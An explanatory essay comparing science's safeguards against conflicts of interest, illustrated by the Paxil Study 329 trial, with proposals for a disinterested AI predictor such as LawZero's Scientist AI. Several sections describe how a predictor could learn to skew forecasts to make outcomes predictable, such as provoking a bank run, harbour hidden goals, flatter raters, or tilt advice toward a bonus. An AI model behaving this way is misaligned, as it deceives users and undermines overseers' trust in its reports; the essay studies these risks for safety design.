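# What science's safeguards against self-interest can teach the design of non-agentic AI

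## What the safeguards in science do and what a predictive AI is

People who report scientific results often have a stake in them, meaning that one outcome would be better for them than another. The stake is most obviously money, but it can also be a reputation or a favourite theory. Researchers, journals and regulators have responded with safeguards such as disclosure rules and blind trials. A related problem has come up in artificial intelligence, where some researchers want to build a very capable AI that only makes predictions. They need those predictions not to lean towards any outcome, even though people will act on them. Science's safeguards are an obvious place to look for ideas, although a trained program may differ from a scientist in ways that make the comparison invalid.

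### A drug trial run by its maker

Between 1994 and 1998 the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran a trial of its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) in 275 adolescents with major depression. In the trial, known as Study 329, each patient took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. In 2001 the psychiatrist Martin Keller and colleagues published the results and concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

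A separate team, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), later went back to the company's records and reached the opposite conclusion in *Restoring Study 329*. They found that scores on a 52-point depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point difference could be due to chance, and it is well below the 4 points that the trial's protocol, written before it began, had set as clinically meaningful. They also counted suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in 11 of 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of 87 on placebo, one of them doubtful. Keller and colleagues had counted 5 patients on paroxetine and 1 on placebo.

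A stake in the result can influence a study at several points between the first idea and the printed paper. Study 329 shows such influence, or at least room for it, at each point.

The first is the choice of question. The company tested its own product in an age group where a good result would help sales. A financial stake can affect this choice even if nobody does anything improper, since companies tend to fund questions whose answers they can use.

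A trial's design can also favor the company's drug. Patients on imipramine, the comparison drug, took about 206 mg a day on average, which Le Noury and colleagues consider high for adolescents. The average was 140 mg in six earlier adult trials that the company had submitted to regulators. A large dose of the comparison drug causes more side effects, which makes the company's own drug look milder, whatever the reason for the dose.

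The company had more discretion over measurement. Doctors at the trial sites described side effects in their own words, and the company translated these into standard terms using its own dictionary, which the protocol had not specified. It coded most suicidal events as "emotional lability". The company's listing also left out some events recorded on patients' forms. The reanalysts found 159 events in the 31 paroxetine forms they checked, while the listing had 136.

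The protocol named two primary outcomes and six secondary ones, and none showed a significant benefit. Keller and colleagues reported four other outcomes as significant, none of which was in the protocol. According to the company's own report, these came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone learned which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it.

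Publication comes last. In *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2012), the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that GSK helped prepare a misleading journal article on the trial and did not make available the data from two other trials in which Paxil had also failed in patients under 18. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a history of industry ghostwriting, a hired medical communications company drafted the article. Retraction Watch noted in *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) that the named authors deny it was ghostwritten.

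GSK agreed to plead guilty to misbranding Paxil, but the government's other claims about the drug remain allegations, and GSK has maintained that the article reflects its authors' honest views. That could well be true, because a stake in a result can bias it through a long series of defensible choices, without anyone lying. The journal attached a formal expression of concern to the article in September 2025 but did not retract it, and a judge has since dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

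### Four safeguards

*Conflict-of-interest rules* either remove a stake or reveal it. A rule that keeps a drug's maker out of a trial altogether would in principle protect all five points, from question to publication, because the people making the choices would gain nothing from choosing one way. Disclosure is weaker because it leaves the stake in place. It protects none of the five points directly, but it helps readers judge how wary to be. Le Noury and colleagues, who criticized Study 329, had stakes too. They disclosed that one of them had been an expert witness against GSK in cases over paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another for analysis in a class action over the trial.

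*Blinding* leaves people with a stake in the result but hides the information they would need to act on it. The capsules in Study 329 all looked the same, so neither the patients nor the doctors rating them knew who was taking what. A doctor who hopes the drug works cannot bias the scores in its favour without knowing which patients are on it. This protects measurement. Blinding can also protect analysis if the analysts work on the data before anyone labels the groups. The reanalysts did something similar when they classified side effects before adding the names of the drugs. Blinding does not constrain which question the sponsor picks or which results it publishes.

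With *preregistration*, researchers write down their hypotheses, outcomes and methods of analysis before they see the data, and file the document where they cannot change it unnoticed. This mainly protects the analysis. Someone who has run dozens of comparisons can nearly always find a few that look good, and a prior list of outcomes shows which ones were added later. Le Noury and colleagues could identify the four extra outcomes because they had the protocol. A public register also gives some protection to publication, because people can see when a registered trial has not been reported. But a researcher can still preregister a bad design, or a question chosen for its convenience.

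*Adversarial replication* uses a researcher's stake in the result instead of suppressing it. Someone who would gain from the opposite result repeats the work and looks hard for errors that the first team had no wish to find. A full replication, with new data, covers design, measurement and analysis. It also makes selective publication harder because the opponent has a strong reason to publish what the first team left out. The reanalysis of Study 329 is a partial case because it used the old data rather than data from a new trial.

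### Predictors and agents

A weather model and a chess program both compute what is likely to happen. Given today's pressures and temperatures, a weather model might return a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and nothing in the calculation ranks rain above sunshine. A chess program also looks ahead, often by estimating the chance of winning from each position, but it then plays the move with the best estimate in order to win. An engineer could easily take the estimating part out of the chess program and use it only to forecast results, or make the weather model much more like the chess program by connecting it to a fleet of cloud-seeding aircraft.

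A *predictor* is an AI system that outputs probabilities in answer to questions and takes no other action. An *agent* is a system that chooses its outputs to bring about outcomes it favours. A predictor is *disinterested* if it has no stake in what its reports bring about. The sociologist Robert Merton used the word in 1942 for one of the norms of science. A disinterested predictor could still forecast in detail how a liar will behave, or what a reader will do after seeing the forecast, as long as it does not choose its answer for the sake of the answer's effects.

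Agency comes in degrees. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues break it into three parts: the range of actions open to a system, its goal-directedness, and its intelligence. They think removing any one of these greatly reduces the danger. They say that a language model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed, at least relative to that text, but that developers can easily make it so with further training on human feedback or with code that acts on its outputs.

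*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for building very capable AI that only predicts, even though agents can do much more. The argument rests on two claims. Developers do not yet know how to specify an agent's goals exactly enough that pursuing them hard does no harm. And an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather power, because both help with nearly any other goal. A predictor with no goals would have no such reason. The paper proposes three uses for such a predictor: helping human scientists, checking actions proposed by less trusted agents, and helping researchers build still more capable AI safely. Somebody could still put a predictor inside an agent, as with the aircraft above, so the argument covers dangers that arise within the predictor but not everything that people might do with it.

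In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea of an AI that only answers questions, or "oracle AI". They thought an oracle might be safer than an AI free to act in the world, though still dangerous, and focused much of their attention on ways to confine and control one. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe this line of work as an attempt to contain a superintelligence that already exists. They plan instead to train the system so that it is very unlikely to form preferences.

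The *Scientist AI* is a predictive AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025. It has a predictor at its centre. Ordinary code around the predictor, the *scaffold*, controls which answers are released. Within the scaffold, a check called the *guardrail* blocks answers that the predictor itself rates as likely to cause harm. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to show its first working products in 2027. For now the Scientist AI is largely a design, and some parts exist only as lists of requirements.

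Scientist AI's designers accept only part of the comparison with human scientists that its name suggests. Human scientists have allegiances and biases, but LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the predictor as closer to a body of theories that one can question than to a person who holds them.

### What the predictor should compute, and how to score it

The designers want the predictor's answers to approximate a *Bayesian posterior*, which is the set of probabilities one gets by updating a prior (the probabilities held beforehand) on a body of evidence. For example, suppose it rains in some city on 5% of January days. With no other information, the prior probability of rain tomorrow is 5%. Then a neighbour, who predicts rain before 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones, says it will rain. Out of 1,000 January days, the neighbour predicts rain before 40 of the 50 rainy days and 95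 of the 950 dry ones. Rain follows 40 of those 135 predictions, so the posterior probability is about 30%.

This calculation uses the fact that the neighbour made the remark as evidence about the weather, without assuming that the remark is true. The Scientist AI's designers intend to treat most human writing the same way. The training data would record that an author made a claim, and the predictor would work out how probable the claim is.

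The posterior is a good target because the prior and the evidence determine it completely, and no term in the calculation represents what anyone wants the answer to be. It can still be wrong if the evidence is thin or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could rig the prior or the data collection to steer the answers, which is similar to a sponsor's control over the question and design of a drug trial. For all but narrow questions, the exact calculation is far too large to carry out, so a neural network has to learn to approximate it.

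Learning requires some measure of how good a forecast was. A *proper scoring rule* is a way of scoring forecasts under which honest reporting scores best on average, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. One well-known example, the Brier score, takes the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not) and squares it, so that lower is better. LawZero's sample query is whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with 0.05 as the output. A forecaster who really believes 5% can expect the following penalties:

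| Reported chance of rain | Penalty if dry | Penalty if it rains | Average penalty expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0500 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.0700 |

The honest report does best, and this is no accident of the numbers. If the forecaster believes p and reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and only the last term depends on the report. It is smallest, at zero, when q equals p.

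Small changes to the scoring rule can remove the incentive to report honestly. If the penalty is the plain gap instead of its square, the same forecaster does best by reporting 0%. If the squared penalty counts double on rainy days, the best report rises from 5% to about 9.5%. Fornasiere and colleagues use this kind of double weighting as their example of how a preference can get into a system that otherwise only classifies. The case for honest reporting also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. A forecast of rain does not make it rain, but a published forecast that a bank will fail may help bring the bank down. Honest reporting may no longer score best for such *performative predictions*, which change the probability of the thing predicted.

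### Where a predictor's stake would come from

The stake in Study 329 is easy to identify because the company sold the drug. Its interest in the result came from outside the research and existed before the first patient enrolled, and a journal could have asked about it on a form. Scientists also have less visible stakes, such as loyalty to a theory, but colleagues can often guess these from a person's career.

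A predictive AI has no salary or shares, so any stake it has in its answers would come from its training, the same process that makes it good at predicting. Training on human writing could teach it to imitate human drives, including self-preservation. Rewarding it for answers that people approve of, as developers do with today's AI assistants, could teach it to choose answers for their effects. Bengio and colleagues call goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified "implicit agency", and warn that it may not show in the system's outputs. A predictor with a hidden goal of this kind might accurately answer every question its developers thought to check, and bias only the answers that mattered to its goal.

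That makes it uncertain whether each of the four safeguards has a workable counterpart in AI when nobody chose the stake and nobody may be able to see it. Disclosure depends on somebody knowing what to disclose, and blinding depends on somebody knowing which information to hide.

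## How rewarding accuracy can give a predictor an interest in the outcome

Developers who reward a predictor only for accuracy can unintentionally give it an interest in the outcome, even if it has no human-like motives. Once its answers affect the world, some lead to outcomes that are easier to predict than others, and those answers earn better scores. A predictor could also acquire an interest in the outcome by imitating human drives or by learning to please its users.

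### Predictions that change what they predict

The term *performative prediction* comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. In their example, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a navigation service whose recommended fastest route becomes congested because so many drivers take it. Neither case involves an attempt to manipulate anyone.

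Even a fairly arbitrary prediction can influence the outcome it predicts. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice in five rounds. After each round, they learned what an AI had predicted and how their choice had turned out. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to it. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Scientist AI could have similar effects, for instance by influencing an election it forecasts.

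Economists worried about the problem long before AI systems existed. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be correct, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. Scoring-rule theorists mostly set the problem aside. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

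To state the problem exactly, let p be the probability that a predictor announces for some event, and let f(p) be the probability of the event after the announcement. If nobody reacts to the forecast, f(p) is the same whatever p is. A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after its own effect on the world, so that

p = f(p)

Some situations have no fixed point, meaning no forecast that remains accurate once people respond to it. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak above one half. Distancing prevents the outbreak, which would otherwise be certain, so every forecast from 0% to 100% is wrong. The example depends on the abrupt jump in the policymakers' response. When the response is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point, and there is exactly one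 if raising the forecast by a percentage point always moves the real probability by less than a percentage point.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for such forecasts. Someone who plans around a 30% forecast needs the figure to be right after everyone has read it. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a predictor that maximises a proper scoring rule would report a fixed point.

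### A bank run

Their main example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The subtracted part is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so these are the fixed points. Any other forecast differs from the real chance it produces. A forecast of 50% reassures people slightly and makes the real chance 47.6%, while a forecast of 70% alarms them and makes it 71.8%.

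Suppose the newspaper scores its AI with the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule. Developers also use this rule, with the sign reversed, to train language models. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast that gave it a probability of 1 scores 0, and any other forecast scores below 0. Oesterheld and colleagues give the formula and the fixed points, and the expected scores follow from them. The table splits each score into the loss due to the event's uncertainty, which even a forecaster who knew its true probability would incur, and the loss due to the difference between the forecast and that probability.

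| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Loss from uncertainty | Loss from misreporting | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.293 | 0.008 | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 | 0 | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.234 | 0.018 | −0.252 |

All three fixed points are equally honest, but 60% scores far worse than the other two because it leaves the outcome close to a coin toss. The best-scoring report is about 97.3%, which is not a fixed point. It overstates the chance of a run by almost four points, which lowers the score by 0.018. But it also frightens enough depositors to make the run more certain than it would be at 90%, which raises the score by 0.091.

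The predictor's best low forecast is 5.5%, which scores −0.301. A high forecast scores better because readers react more strongly to changes in that range. Near 90%, each extra point in the forecast raises the real chance of a run by about 0.64 points, compared with only 0.4 near 10%. So this predictor gets its best score by bringing about a bank run, even though the scoring rule contains no reference to banks and no preference for a run over calm.

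The Brier score produces a cruder distortion here. Its best report is 100%, after which a run is 94.6% likely.

### Why the score favours predictable outcomes

The Brier score makes the reason easy to see. Its expected penalty splits into two terms, as it did for the rain forecast, but the real chance is now f(p):

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

The first term measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest when the real chance is 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. The second term is the penalty for misreporting. A forecast of rain affects only the second term, but a performative prediction affects both, so the predictor can accept a larger penalty for misreporting in order to make the event less uncertain.

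This trade is nearly always worth making, at least to a small degree. At a fixed point the misreporting term is zero. Because it is a square, a small step away from the fixed point costs almost nothing. A gap of one percentage point adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. The same step changes the uncertainty term roughly in proportion to its size, unless the real chance happens to be 50% or the forecast has no influence at that point. So a small enough step towards certainty gains more than it loses. The predictor keeps going until the two effects balance, which under the Brier score happens when

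p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

Here f′(p) is the slope of f, meaning how many points the real chance moves when the forecast moves by one.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, works out a simple case in which a forecast pulls the real chance part of the way towards itself. Suppose an event starts with a 70% chance and the pull is a quarter of the way. An honest forecast of 70% would stay correct, but a forecast of 80% gets the best expected Brier score. It raises the chance to 72.5%, so it is wrong by 7.5 percentage points, yet it lowers the expected penalty, though only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.205. Chan also considers events that react the other way, such as an election where a predicted landslide keeps the favourite's supporters at home. There the best-scoring forecast is less extreme than the truth, because confident forecasts make the result harder to predict.

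*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the post in which some of these results first appeared, compares the predictor to a trader in a betting market. Maximising a proper scoring rule is mathematically equivalent to trading in such a market. A trader who believes an event is 60% likely buys every contract on it priced below 60 cents on the dollar. The trader would then profit if the event happened, and so "has a stake in this outcome". Buying a few more contracts at a slight loss may be worthwhile if it makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the contracts the trader already holds. The last price the trader pays then no longer shows what the trader believes.

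A predictor can also benefit from a false report when it only predicts what would happen under each available action and leaves the choice to a decision-maker. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker wants a project to succeed and has two plans, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. If the predictor reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks the first plan and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it instead reports 20% for the first plan, the decision-maker picks the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty drops to about 0.19. The decision-maker never finds out that the 20% was false because the first plan isn't tried.

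A proper scoring rule, one that passes the usual test for honest reporting, can also favour one outcome. The post proves that such rules exist and gives an example equivalent to the Brier score plus one point if the event occurs. A forecaster without influence can't gain or lose the extra point by changing the report, but the point rewards a forecaster with influence for making the event happen.

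### How large the distortion is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem in the bank run example is general. For any strictly proper scoring rule (one where an honest report is the only best one when forecasts have no influence), there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report scores better. They also show that if the function f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report short of certainty has zero probability of being a fixed point. That report is a fixed point only if the predictor's influence, or its gain from greater certainty, is exactly zero there.

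A better choice of scoring rule helps when the event has only two possible outcomes, such as run or no run. If there is a known limit on how steeply the real chance responds to the forecast, some scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to the honest one as desired. But that rule must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. Suppose the slope of the response never exceeds one quarter and the error has to stay within one percentage point. Under the exponential rule that the post proposes, the same small misreport then lowers the expected score about 65 times as much when the true probability is 67% as when it is 50%, and about 270,000 times as much at 75% as at 25%. A predictor trained on such a score might learn very little about low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this precision has a similar imbalance.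 If there are several fixed points, the rule still rewards the predictor for steering towards one of the extreme ones.

The encouraging result for two outcomes does not hold for three or more. For any limit above zero on the predictor's influence, there is some error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, and when influence is small, that error is at least proportional to it. Most questions worth asking a very capable predictor have more than two possible answers, so this second result probably matters more.

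Boeken and colleagues prove a related impossibility theorem for forecasts that depend on a chosen action, but they also find a way around it. The scorer can estimate how uncertain the outcome was and subtract that from the score, which removes the reward for predictability and leaves only the penalty for misreporting. However, their estimates need at least two observed outcomes for each action taken. That is feasible for traffic on a road, which people drive every day, but hard for a bank that either fails this year or doesn't.

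In simulations where the real chance changes linearly with the forecast, the size of the error depends heavily on the scoring rule. When a one-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by a quarter of a point, the worst error is about 5 points under the logarithmic rule and 12.5 under the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished in time. The straight-line distance between the reported and real probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. Wrongly moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of about 0.1. The reports were even further from the fixed points, at an average distance of 0.152.

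These are toy models, and nobody knows what f looks like for a real predictor. The post lists several simplifying assumptions, including that the predictor maximises its score.

### How this could happen without anyone intending it

That last assumption matters because developers do not normally train predictors to maximise their scores by influencing the world. They usually use gradient descent, in which a program compares a network's answers with known outcomes and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the error. Outcomes taken from historical records were settled before the network gave any answer, so no adjustment can reward the network for influencing them.

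Retraining on new outcomes can be harmless too, if each round treats the latest outcomes as given. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast, sees how often runs follow, and publishes that frequency as its next forecast. A first forecast below 60% then drifts to 10%, and one above 60% drifts to 90%. The starting point decides between them, while the difference in their scores plays no part. (This still leaves something to choose, and Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, warns that a capable system could exploit whatever rule picks one self-fulfilling answer over another.)

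So the predictor's stake in the outcome must have another source. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways it could arise even if nobody deliberately trains for it.

The first is search, in which a model might compare several possible predictions and output the one with the best expected score. Its designers may have built it to do this, or it may have learned to during training. Search requires at least a simple planning system that can estimate what each answer would cause and choose between them.

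Selection can favor a model whose forecasts influence the outcome, even though the model need not represent that influence. Developers sometimes train many models side by side, discard the ones with the worst scores and copy the best. Imagine two bank forecasters, one that always reports the 90% fixed point and one that habitually announces 97%. If readers react as in the newspaper example and the developers score both models on what happens after publication, the exaggerator averages −0.252 and the honest one −0.325, so the developers keep the exaggerator. Hudson points out that economic competition can select in the same way. Customers who buy the forecasts with the best track record would have much the same effect.

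A third possibility is that a model learns only from historical data and then generalises badly. On historical data, a model that optimises for matching the facts and a model that optimises for its score give the same answers, so training cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ after release, once the second kind of model infers that its answers can change the facts. This route also requires a system that can plan, and it is less certain than the first two. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues describe a more benign possibility, in which a model trained only on historical data never learns to take its own influence into account. If its model of the world is otherwise accurate, it would look for an answer that matches its own beliefs, which leads to fixed points. The theorems do not settle which would happen.

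Hudson's last route is that developers might build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates. Whether this route would require planning or only selection depends on the process. But the reassurance above would no longer apply, because it relied on how gradient descent treats historical outcomes.

Hudson also tested the effects of this incentive in a small simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model predicted the results of each action, and a simulated user chose an action based on those predictions. Hudson deliberately let the training signal run through the model's influence on the user's choice. The model learned to steer the user towards predictable actions, so it became very accurate about whichever action the user took, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial rise. The user's results stopped improving at that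 point, while they kept improving in runs that scored predictors against each other. Because Hudson built the incentive in, the experiment does not show how often it would appear by accident.

### How this stake differs from a scientist's

SmithKline Beecham stood to gain from a finding that paroxetine worked, whereas a predictor rewarded for accuracy gains from whatever outcome it can make most certain. In the bank example that outcome is a run, but only because readers respond more strongly to high forecasts. If the response curve were exactly mirrored, so that readers responded more strongly to reassurance, the same predictor, scored the same way, would announce about a 3% chance of a run and thereby make the actual chance about 6%.

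So a declaration of interests would have no favoured conclusion to list. A truthful one would say that the developers reward the predictor for accurate forecasts, which most readers would find reassuring. Publishing the scoring rule would expose any bonus for one outcome. But with an ordinary symmetric rule, the direction of the bias depends on how people react to each possible forecast, and usually nobody knows that.

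A good track record doesn't rule out this kind of stake either. Perdomo shows that a predictor can shape events so that they look exactly as if they had been drawn from its own forecasts. An observer might then think it predicts very well and has no influence on events. The newspaper's AI would be slightly easier to detect, because only 94% of the events it gave a 97% chance would happen, but that looks like ordinary overconfidence. To measure the damage, someone would have to know how many of those banks would have survived if the forecast had been different.

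For human experts, Chan suggests paying a flat fee whatever they predict and fining them if an audit shows that they misreported. With a flat fee, they earn no more when outcomes are predictable. If they are instead paid by a proper scoring rule, larger fines reduce the distortion in Chan's models but don't eliminate it. Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audit also works only if someone has a fair idea of the true probability. A flat fee could not train a predictor on its own, because every answer would get the same score.

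## Removing the stake, by conflict-of-interest rules and by training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues at LawZero think a predictor will report honestly if its training never gives it a stake in the consequences of its answers. Two kinds of conflict-of-interest rule similarly remove the stake from a decision. *Recusal* means people with a stake step aside, as when a journal editor hands a friend's manuscript to a colleague. *Divestment* means they give up the stake, for instance by selling their shares in a drug company before joining a trial of its product.

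Disclosing a stake leaves it in place, but is much more common than removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found disclosure in virtually every policy meant to deal with conflicts of interest. Their example of removal is from accounting, where regulators pushed firms to separate auditing from consulting. An auditor whose firm also sells advice to the client has a reason to be lenient with the client's accounts, and separation removes that reason.

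### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence on how much a stake matters comes from comparing drug trials by who paid for them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled such comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). If 50 of 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would.

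Bias does not account for all of this gap, because sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, and companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But Lundh and colleagues also found that a sponsored trial's conclusions were less likely to agree with its own results (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). Better drugs would not explain that, since a paper's conclusions should match its results whoever paid for the trial. This finding comes from only six papers. The review also provides little evidence on how much sponsorship inflates a drug's apparent benefit. Nineteen papers reported on this, but in forms too different to pool, according to Global Family Doctor's *557 Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

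The standard checklists for judging a trial's risk of bias did not account for the difference. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in a University of Sydney statement (2017) that nobody had a validated way to detect such subtle, systematic biases. That is a good argument for removing stakes instead of relying on inspection to catch their effects.

More recent figures fit this pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 funded partly by industry (80%). Openness about methods made no clear difference. Trials with a publicly available protocol favoured the sponsor 90% of the time and those without one 84%, a gap that could be due to chance. However, heavily cited trials are not typical, and people may cite them partly because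 their results are favourable.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Disclosing a conflict of interest should help readers correct for bias, even if it doesn't reduce the bias itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accuracy, while others advised them. The experimenters gave some advisers a conflict of interest by paying them more when the estimate was high, and disclosed this to some of the estimators.

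Those who knew about the conflict still did not discount the advice enough. Worse, disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. According to Cain and colleagues, an adviser who expects the advice to be discounted has a strategic reason to exaggerate, and one who has given fair warning may feel entitled to. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011) reports their later experiments on both mechanisms.

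Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that some studies find disclosure helpful, and that feedback, penalties and professional norms may limit the harm. But they argue that most of the favourable experiments made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying on purpose. A doctor with a consulting contract is usually not lying, and a patient who hears about the contract has little idea what to do with the information.

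Evidence from actual disclosure laws is mixed too. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of American rules on drug companies' payments to doctors. A Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A 2012 federal law hardly changed average payments, but companies then paid larger sums to fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

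Don Moore, who co-wrote the coin-jar study, concluded in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people should try harder to eliminate conflicts of interest, not just disclose them. This is difficult in medicine because companies pay for many of the trials, and a researcher who sells their shares may still be attached to a theory they have held for twenty years. The developers of a predictor are better placed, at least in principle, because they choose everything that the training rewards.

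### Rewarding accuracy about settled facts only

Chan's flat fee cannot train a predictor, so Bengio and colleagues keep the reward for accuracy but restrict what the reward can depend on. Training compares the predictor's answers only with a dataset that the developers have already fixed.

They call this *consequence-invariant training* and first state it as an informal rule. Training must contain no signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what follows from releasing its answers. The rule applies whether those consequences have already happened or the developers only predict or hope for them. It covers the objective (the formula whose value training reduces), the procedure that adjusts the network, and the choice of *checkpoint* (which of the copies saved during training the developers go on to use).

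The rule also applies to choosing between checkpoints, which is easy to overlook. A developer would break it by keeping the exaggerating bank forecaster because it scored better after publication, even if every training step had used only historical records.

The rule also excludes rewards for good consequences. Developers must not favour a predictor because its forecasts prevent bank runs, since that would also reward false forecasts that calm depositors. In the Scientist AI, the guardrail is responsible for preventing harm, and it relies on the predictor's estimates.

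The predictor still has to learn about consequences. Developers may ask it how likely a bank run would be if a newspaper announced a 90% chance of one, and they may penalise a wrong answer, but they must not penalise it because a run took place. LawZero illustrates the danger with a Brazilian footballer who wants to be right about the World Cup, so he predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. The rule is like paying him only for correct accounts of past matches, even though he also has to answer questions about the next one.

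Bengio and colleagues sketch one way to build this, by separating the predictor's explanations of existing data from its forecasts. Training fits the explanations to the data and the forecasts to the explanations. A stop-gradient lets the forecasts use the explanations but prevents errors in the forecasts from changing them. Without it, training might favor an explanation of the past because of what that explanation implies for the future.

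### The contrast with training on human approval

The rule would forbid the way today's AI assistants are trained. Developers first train a network to imitate human writing, then adjust it by trial and error. In part of this second stage, people rate the network's answers, or another AI system predicts their ratings, and the network is adjusted to produce answers that are rated higher. A rating is a consequence of the answer because it depends on how the answer affects the reader.

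Bengio points out in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that raters can be flattered, deceived or left uninformed. Text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true. An assistant trained on ratings therefore has a stake in its reader's reaction, much as a consultant has a stake in whether the client renews the contract. The Scientist AI's predictor would have no such stake, because its score would not depend on who read the answer or what they thought of it.

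Disclosing an interest doesn't remove it, in AI systems or in people. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes tests in which language models gave business advice that could affect a chief executive's bonus. In one trial, the company expected operating income of $9.77 million, and the executive would receive $250,000 if it reached $9.8 million. Cancelling a research programme would save $75,000 and lift income past the target. Models in these tests sometimes mentioned the bonus openly but gave it as a business reason for their advice, instead of treating it as an interest to set aside. They may not have classed the bonus as a conflict, and the experiments don't show that they recognised one and suppressed it.

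### The same idea as a symmetry

A developer could follow the informal rule and still introduce a preference by accident, for example through a quirk in the objective that nobody thought of as a reward. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a formal condition on how training treats different predictors, regardless of what the developers meant to reward.

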